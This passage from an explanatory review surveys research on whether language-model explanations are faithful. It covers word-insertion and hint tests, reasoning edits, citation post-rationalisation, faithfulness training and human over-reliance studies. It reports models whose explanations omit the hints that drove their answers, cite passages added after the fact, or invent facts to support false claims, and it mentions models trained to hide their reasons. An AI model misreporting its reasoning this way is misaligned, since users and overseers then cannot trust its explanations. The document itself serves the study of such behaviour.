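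A more serious problem is that a model can pass by repeating the whole input, which always includes the inserted word. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) therefore also checks whether explanations leave out words that had little effect. Siegel and colleagues simplified this to a correlation between two yes-or-no facts: did the word change the label, and does the explanation mention it? With a, b, c and d as the numbers of cases in each cell of this table,

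| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Label changed | a | b |
| Label unchanged | c | d |

the score is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Suppose 100 insertions change the label and 100 don't. A model whose explanations mention 60 of the first group and 20 of the second has a φ of about 0.41. A model whose explanations mention 60 of each has a φ of 0, although both models would get the same score on the original test.

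Siegel and colleagues ran 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets, including e-SNLI, and tested 75 models. Within each model family, larger models gave more faithful explanations. Faithfulness also rose with accuracy on the task.

Even a large model can fail badly on a single case. One source text describes an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters "the building", and the claim is that the older man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave entailment a probability of 0.2%. Adding the word "greyish" before "building" raised this to 93.8%. The model's generated explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. But the man was also sweeping the ground in the original text, for which the model's classification was neutral.

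Siegel and colleagues caution that these are ordinary common-sense tasks, where a plausible reason will often be the true one. Their results may not hold for a model whose training rewarded hiding its reasons.

### Adding a hint

A tester can also add a hint to the prompt, such as "A professor thinks this claim is refuted." If the label changes to match the hint, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. Turpin et al. (2023) used this approach to show that cues in a prompt could change a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning.

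*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

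A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answer texts. This gap is the more worrying result for a system that displays explanations, because a user who saw only the answer text would usually not learn about the hint, even when the model had written about it in its reasoning.

These rates depend on who or what decides whether a text acknowledges the hint. Young reports that three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, though the gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is too large for the choice of method to explain.

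### Cutting or altering the reasoning

The word and hint tests change the input. A third test changes the reasoning itself, and so applies only when the model writes the reasoning before the label:

1. Save the model's reasoning and label.
2. Cut the reasoning short, or introduce a mistake into it.
3. Have the model give a label based on the edited reasoning.
4. Check whether the label has changed.

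Suppose the model's reasoning about the museum claim includes "The museum started charging in May." A tester could change "May" to "June" and have the model continue. If the label is still "refuted", it probably didn't depend on that sentence. The model may have computed the label before writing anything, or may have used the source text instead of the altered sentence.

According to Young, Lanham et al. used such edits on Claude models in 2023 and found that how much the reasoning affected the answer varied widely between tasks. A result from one task may therefore not hold for another.

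Reasoning can pass this test and still omit the main cause of the label. Suppose the professor's hint leads a model to look for reasons to refute the claim, and the model writes a convincing argument about the charges. Changing that argument might well change the label, so the reasoning is causally faithful, but it isn't explanatorily faithful because it doesn't mention the hint.

Herrewijnen and colleagues caution against treating a single run as definitive evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a large language model's explanations and labels can both vary between runs. They also note that asking for an explanation may change the model's decision. A tester should therefore repeat each test and use the same prompt as the deployed system.

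### Predicting the model's other answers

Hint tests work only if hints change the model's answers, which happens less often with newer models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with a similar input. If a model refuted the museum claim because charges started in May, an observer should be able to predict that it would support the same claim about April.

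They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mostly on yes-or-no questions about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw a question and the tested model's answer, and predicted its answer to a similar question, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

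gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations carried information about how the models decide.

But much of that information didn't come from the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The average gain for each family fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5. Self-explanations were consistently better, which is evidence that models have some access to their own reasons, but explanations from other models provided about nine tenths of the benefit. A second model is therefore a more reasonable choice than the argument about the three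 museum classifiers implies, at least when the two models tend to decide similarly. A classifier that relies on an accidental clue in its training data might be an exception.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, and its explanation was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

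Random variation in the answers also limits how well anyone can predict them, but it doesn't account for most of the shortfall. An observer who knew the most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, compared with 35.6% from its explanations.

### Citations added to fit an answer

A generated explanation can also cite passages from the source, which seems to combine the strengths of free text and copied evidence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a citation is faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and influenced it. A model might answer from memory and then look for a passage that agrees, which they call post-rationalisation. They class any system that adds sources after the answer as unfaithful by design, which would include a selector that runs after the classifier.

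They looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer questions with citations:

1. The model answered questions from real users, with five Wikipedia passages for each question, and cited passages for parts of its answer.
2. The researchers took a cited phrase, usually only two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
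3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage among its sources.
4. They checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

The added phrase has no context, so it isn't evidence for anything. The results cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the new answer contained the original phrase. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

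The paper's statement that "up to 57%" of citations lacked faithfulness comes from these results. The passages had been altered to attract a citation, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. The results do show that the model often cites a passage because the passage contains matching words. It is less certain whether the answer came from memory. A passage on the right subject might also provide some support once it contains the missing name, which would help explain why relevant passages attracted far more citations than random ones. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and didn't examine its internal states.

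### Training for faithfulness

Training a model on human explanations teaches it to give the reasons people would give, so a developer who wants it to give its own reasons first has to find out what they are. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, blanked out each word of an input in turn and took the word whose removal lowered the label's probability most as the model's reason. They then trained two Tulu-2 models to identify this word by naming it, blanking it out of the input, or replacing it so that the label would change. In the final test, an explanation passed if making the corresponding edit changed the label. The table gives the percentage that passed on SNLI.

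| Form of explanation | 7B model, before | After | 13B model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 19.9 | 45.7 | 17.7 | 29.9 |
| Blank it out | 24.4 | 35.5 | 31.7 | 30.6 |
| Replace it | 7.6 | 17.0 | 24.3 | 19.2 |

Training helped in most of the settings tested, but the larger model got slightly worse at blanking out and replacing words on SNLI. Training on correct labels alone helped little or not at all, so the improvement came from the explanations.

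The pass rates are low partly because explanations were limited to one word. On a set of social media posts labelled positive or negative, only 30% to 34% of the constructed explanations that named or blanked out a word passed the test themselves. For the other posts, removing any single word would not have changed the label.

The trained model in effect predicts the result of a removal test. When a classifier's source text has only a few sentences, running the test takes little compute and is more reliable than predicting its result. Training is more useful for reasons that are hard to isolate by removing text, but Doi and colleagues didn't train models to write free text.

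In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain their answers faithfully using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. They inserted a word into each input, then rewarded the model for mentioning the word in its explanation if the word had changed the answer, and for leaving it out otherwise. For example, adding "secretly" to a sentence about Jordan staying late to finish a colleague's report might change the predicted motive from being helpful to taking credit. The explanation should then mention the secrecy.

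The models were first trained with supervised learning to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their decision. The correlation between Llama3.1-8B's yes-or-no answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54. But when asked to explain their decisions, these models still often failed to mention words they could identify as influential. With reinforcement learning, φ for the explanations reached 0.54 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B.

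Some of that increase may not reflect better reporting. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which words were influential, and they didn't update these records as the models changed, so the models' answers may have shifted towards the outdated records. The explanations also became shorter, which lowers the risk of mentioning an irrelevant word but leaves less for a reader to check.

The training also carried over only weakly to other kinds of influence. After being trained to report inserted words, Llama3.1-8B scored 0.18 on hints about what a user believed, and Qwen3-8B showed no transfer to these hints. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained to report an influential adverb would also report that it had ignored the source text and classified the claim by its wording.

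## Selected sentences and generated explanations compared

Inserting a word into the input and checking whether it appears in the explanation is a reasonable test of free-text explanations, but it makes little sense for a copied sentence. To compare the two kinds, researchers need a task that either could help with. Sun says an explanation has utility if it helps people do what they are trying to do, such as predict the model's other answers or judge a claim correctly, and treats utility as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

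### Predicting the model's next answer

The most direct comparison is by Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They explained the answers of three models and tested each explanation in four steps:

1. The model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a question about it.
2. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, sees the question, the answer and a second question about the same passage. It predicts how the first model will answer the second question.
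3. The judge predicts again, this time with an explanation of the first answer.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the model's actual answer.

The gain is the percentage-point rise in exact matches over 1,204 pairs of questions. Some questions have no answer in the passage, and the model is supposed to decline those.

One kind of explanation quotes the sentence that most influenced the first answer. Hong and Roth found this sentence with MExGen, a method that perturbs parts of the passage and measures how the probability of the answer changes. They didn't choose the sentence by similarity, so their results don't directly apply to explanations that quote the most similar sentence.

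| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| That sentence and word together | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| The same evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Explanation requested alongside the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

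The influential sentence helped the judge more than the explanation requested alongside the answer, and step-by-step reasoning helped most. Length doesn't explain this order, since for Llama the version with the sentence averaged 36 words, the requested explanation 26 and the reasoning 31. Every kind of explanation also turned some of the judge's correct predictions wrong. For Llama, the sentence corrected 265 predictions and made 61 wrong, while the reasoning corrected 332 and made 43 wrong.

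Part of the gain from quoting the influential sentence doesn't depend on its influence. A randomly chosen sentence raised exact matches for Llama by 4.5 points, about a quarter of the influential sentence's 16.9. This is probably because the judge's prompt doesn't include the passage, so any quoted sentence gives the judge some of the text the model had read. Rewriting the evidence may have done so badly because it removes some of that text. In one example, the influential sentence credits the engineer Arthur Woolf with an invention in 1804 and a patent in 1805. GPT-4o-mini's version keeps the patent, which answers the first question, but drops the invention, which a second question could easily have been about.

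The other 12 points or so are evidence that a sentence the model relied on helps an observer more than an arbitrary one. The most similar sentence would probably also help more than a random one, because a question often resembles the sentence that answers it, but whether it would come close to 16.9 is unknown.

Hong and Roth also gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. For each of the three models, reasoning from the other two produced 87% to 94% of the gain that the model's own reasoning did. Mayne and colleagues found a similar share, nine tenths, for explanations from other model families. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from working out what the passage implies, which any competent reader could do, and only a small part from information about the particular model.

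The figures for sentences are also less stable than those for reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge for Llama, the gain from the sentence fell to 3.9 points, while the gain from reasoning was still 17.9. Hong and Roth also trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three models, with and without explanations in the training data. Adding the influential sentences changed exact matches by between −1.0 and 0.2 points. Adding the reasoning raised them by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral.

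### Reasoning against shorter explanations

The large advantage of step-by-step reasoning may be specific to this set-up. Hong and Roth's earlier paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), used yes-or-no general-knowledge questions and small variations on them. For example, the follow-up to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might ask about a sports car. Reasoning raised a weaker judge's accuracy by 30.2 points, and an explanation written after the answer raised it by 31.5. For a stronger judge, which was already more accurate without explanations, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. Human participants also predicted better with explanations.

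Mayne and colleagues found the opposite order for the Qwen 3 models, where explanations written for users helped observers more than the raw reasoning did, even though the reasoning was 5.4 times as long. They suggest that the length may have made the useful parts harder to find.

Reasoning may have helped in the passage test partly because it supplied information the judge couldn't see, which would make these results easier to reconcile. In both examples that Hong and Roth print, the reasoning led the judge to predict that the model would decline to answer. This was correct in one example, where the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but the question was about an Office of Eastern Medicine. In the other, the model had answered. A user who has the source text open can check such details directly, so reasoning might have less of an advantage in a fact-checking display.

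### Asking the model to quote its evidence

A developer can also ask a language model to quote the part of the input that justifies its label. The quote looks like an extractive rationale, but the model generates it, and the quoted words may not be the ones that influenced the label.

Brandl and Eberle (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, compared the text that four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters quoted to explain their classifications with the text people had marked. On short film reviews, agreement was mostly moderate (Cohen's kappa between 0.4 and 0.6). On climate claims, each paired with five statements from Wikipedia, kappa was only 0.12 to 0.24. People found these claims hard too, and agreement among the three annotators averaged 0.36. One claim, that the polar bear population has been growing,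 gave no period or region, and one of the statements retrieved for it mentioned bears but not polar bears.

For the film reviews and a set of news articles about forced labour, Brandl and Eberle also masked words and measured how quickly the model's preference for the correct answer fell. It fell faster at first when they masked the words the model had quoted than when they masked the words ranked highest by two gradient-based attribution methods. The attribution methods gave heavy weight to formatting, such as the marker that opens the text, which readers would not accept as a reason.

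However, the comparison favored the quotes. Brandl and Eberle ordered the quoted words by testing which ones had the largest effect, but used the attribution methods' own rankings for the other words. Masking the quoted words in random order had a weaker effect.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, reached the opposite conclusion with fine-tuned models, which are closer to the classifiers considered here. They fine-tuned three models on 5,000 examples each from e-SNLI and FEVER, then asked each model for the same number of important words as people had marked, starting with the most important. They masked those words and measured how often the label changed, which the table gives as a percentage. Input × gradient is one of the attribution methods they tested.

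| Masked words | e-SNLI, Mistral | e-SNLI, Llama-2 | e-SNLI, Llama-3 | FEVER, Mistral | FEVER, Llama-2 | FEVER, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| Named by the model | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 | 7.3 | 8.3 | 11.3 |
| Input × gradient | 41.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 11.7 | 11.3 | 14.0 |
| Marked by people | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 18.7 | 14.3 | 18.0 |
| All words | 68.7 | 57.3 | 81.3 | 23.0 | 19.3 | 29.7 |

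On e-SNLI, two of the three models named words that mattered less than randomly chosen words. The differences on FEVER were small, partly because even masking everything changed fewer than a third of the labels. Attribution still did better than the models' own choices in every column.

Before fine-tuning, the same test was nearly useless. Some models gave the same label to over 80% of the e-SNLI pairs, and masking every word changed none of Mistral's labels. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that low accuracy of this kind explains why earlier studies of faithfulness disagreed. But low accuracy can't fully explain the conflict with Brandl and Eberle's results, because their models labelled the film reviews almost perfectly.

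Fine-tuning generally brought the attributions closer to human markings but made little improvement to the words the models themselves named. On FEVER, the words the fine-tuned models named matched the human markings less well than random words did. Mistral, Llama-2 and Llama-3 scored 26, 20 and 33 out of 100, while random words scored 34. Training on labels alone gives a model no practice in naming evidence, so developers shouldn't expect a language model fine-tuned as a classifier to quote its reasons reliably.

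### Quotes that come with wrong labels

Even an unfaithful quote would be useful if a wrong label usually came with a visibly wrong quote. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) looked for this pattern in GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For 300 items from each of five datasets with human-marked evidence, the models quoted evidence and then chose a label.

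On the biomedical claims in SciFact, the overlap between GPT-4's quotes and the experts' markings was 0.76 out of 1 when the label was right and 0.11 when it was wrong. On MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages, GPT-4's overlap was 0.71 when the label was right and 0.59 when it was wrong, while Gemini's was 0.67 either way.

The contrast on SciFact is probably less useful to a user than it looks. SciFact includes claims that the source neither supports nor refutes, for which the experts marked nothing. If a model wrongly labels such a claim "supported", the overlap is 0 whichever sentence it quotes. GPT-4's scores fit this kind of mistake, because its quotes for wrong labels rarely missed marked evidence but were mostly unmarked text. A user doesn't have the experts' markings, so they would just see a relevant sentence under the label.

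Elbakian and Carton then gave the models the human-marked evidence to find out why the labels were wrong. In 40 of its 55 errors on HealthFC, a set of medical questions, GPT-4 had missed evidence that it could interpret correctly when given it. In the largest group of its errors on MultiRC (17 of 41), GPT-4 had quoted the right evidence and still chosen the wrong label. A careful reader has a good chance of catching this second kind of error, because the quoted evidence contradicts the label.

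In one invented example, a moderation model removes a comment that praises a restaurant's barbecue and uses a swear word for emphasis. The generated explanation calls the word a personal attack. A reader who sees only that explanation has no reason to object, but the mistake is obvious to anyone who sees the quoted sentence.

A quote can differ from the human markings without being wrong. GPT-4 missed much of the marked evidence for 67 of the SciFact claims. For 34 of these, it gave the right label both when the researchers supplied the marked evidence and when they deleted it from the source, so either the remaining text was enough or the model could label the claim without the source.

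Models don't always copy source text accurately. GPT-4 failed to return any exact quote for 0.3% of SciFact items, while GPT-4 Turbo failed for 40.3% of Evidence Inference items, which have much longer documents. A program can catch these failures by searching the source for the quoted text.

### What readers do when the model is wrong

A judge model's predictions may not reflect how people use an explanation. In an early study with 80 crowd workers, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared source passages with generated explanations. Each person judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. Three other groups saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation ChatGPT had based on those paragraphs, or both. A fifth group saw two ChatGPT texts, one arguing that the claim was true and one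 that it was false.

On average, people were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. Reading the explanation was also much faster, at 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 for the paragraphs. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims, and the results look very different when these are separated out:

| Shown with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
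|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People given a wrong explanation were less accurate than if they had guessed at random. Adding the paragraphs helped only slightly, and the difference could be due to chance. Arguments for both sides made people more accurate when ChatGPT was wrong but less accurate when it was right, partly because ChatGPT could invent facts to support a false claim. For example, Joe Torre ranked fifth among baseball managers by number of wins, but ChatGPT's argument for the claim that he ranked third attributed that ranking to Wikipedia.

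The 2023 model made more mistakes than current models do, but the danger is in how readers respond to a mistake. A more serious limitation here is that people who saw the explanation also saw a verdict, while those who saw only the paragraphs did not. A most similar sentence appears under a label, so the label could mislead readers in the same way.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by always showing the model's answer. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions, with or without an explanation and with or without links to three sources. When the model's answer was wrong, people chose the right answer in 21.8% of cases with the answer alone, 17.2% with an explanation, 31.8% with links and 23.1% with both. These figures are low because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong.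 When the model was right, explanations helped more than links did, with people choosing the right answer in 78.2% of cases against 73.4%.

People opened a link in only 22% to 28% of the cases where they had one. A sentence copied onto the screen might be more effective than a link because people can read it without clicking, but a single sentence leaves out most of what they could have checked.

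Explanations did less harm when they contradicted themselves. One answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time with inconsistent explanations like this, compared with 16.7% when a wrong explanation was consistent. Better-written explanations of wrong answers may therefore be more dangerous.

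Easy access to evidence may reduce the danger that an explanation will persuade people to accept a wrong verdict. In the fact-checking study reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), participants could open two passages of evidence with one click. They accepted 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when they had an explanation of the verdict and 35.5% when they had none, a difference that could be due to chance.

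With an explanation, only 55% to 57% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 83% without one. Every participant had access to the passages, so the study can't establish that this access prevented the over-reliance Si and colleagues saw. Warren and colleagues also hid the passages' sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of reliability. A copied sentence containing a number might gain unearned trust for the same reason.

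Free text can also persuade without any evidence. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), people rated the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions from 1 to 5. When GPT-4o argued for a wrong answer, that answer's average rating rose by almost half a point. When it argued against the right answer, that answer's rating fell by more than a full point. The arguments mostly pointed to possible circumstances, such as a bedroom being shared and so not private. A selector can mislead by picking the wrong sentence, but it can't add an argument that isn't in the source.

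Step-by-step reasoning helped the judge model most in Hong and Roth's passage test, but people find it hard to tell from such reasoning how the model worked. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 participants tried to identify which parts of a reasoning text depended on which others. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The answers that most participants agreed on were right only 40% of the time.

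### Four ways to supply a reason

Ablation takes little compute when the classifier is small and the source is short, but Elbakian and Carton consider the overhead of older extractive methods impractical for large language models. An ordinary classifier needs a second model to generate quotes or free-text explanations.

| | Can it contain invented text? | Does it depend on the classifying model? | Does it state an inference? | What does it cost? |
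|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence chosen by similarity | No | No, if the selector is separate | No | One similarity score per sentence |
| Sentence chosen by ablation | No | Yes, through measured effects on the output | No | One extra run of the classifier per sentence |
| Sentence quoted by a model | Yes, but a text search can detect it | Yes, if the same model chose the label, though the quote may not be what it relied on | No | A short generated text and a check against the source |
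| Free text | Yes, and it is harder to detect | Yes, if the same model chose the label, though the text may omit its reasons | Yes | A longer generated text and the reader's time to verify it |
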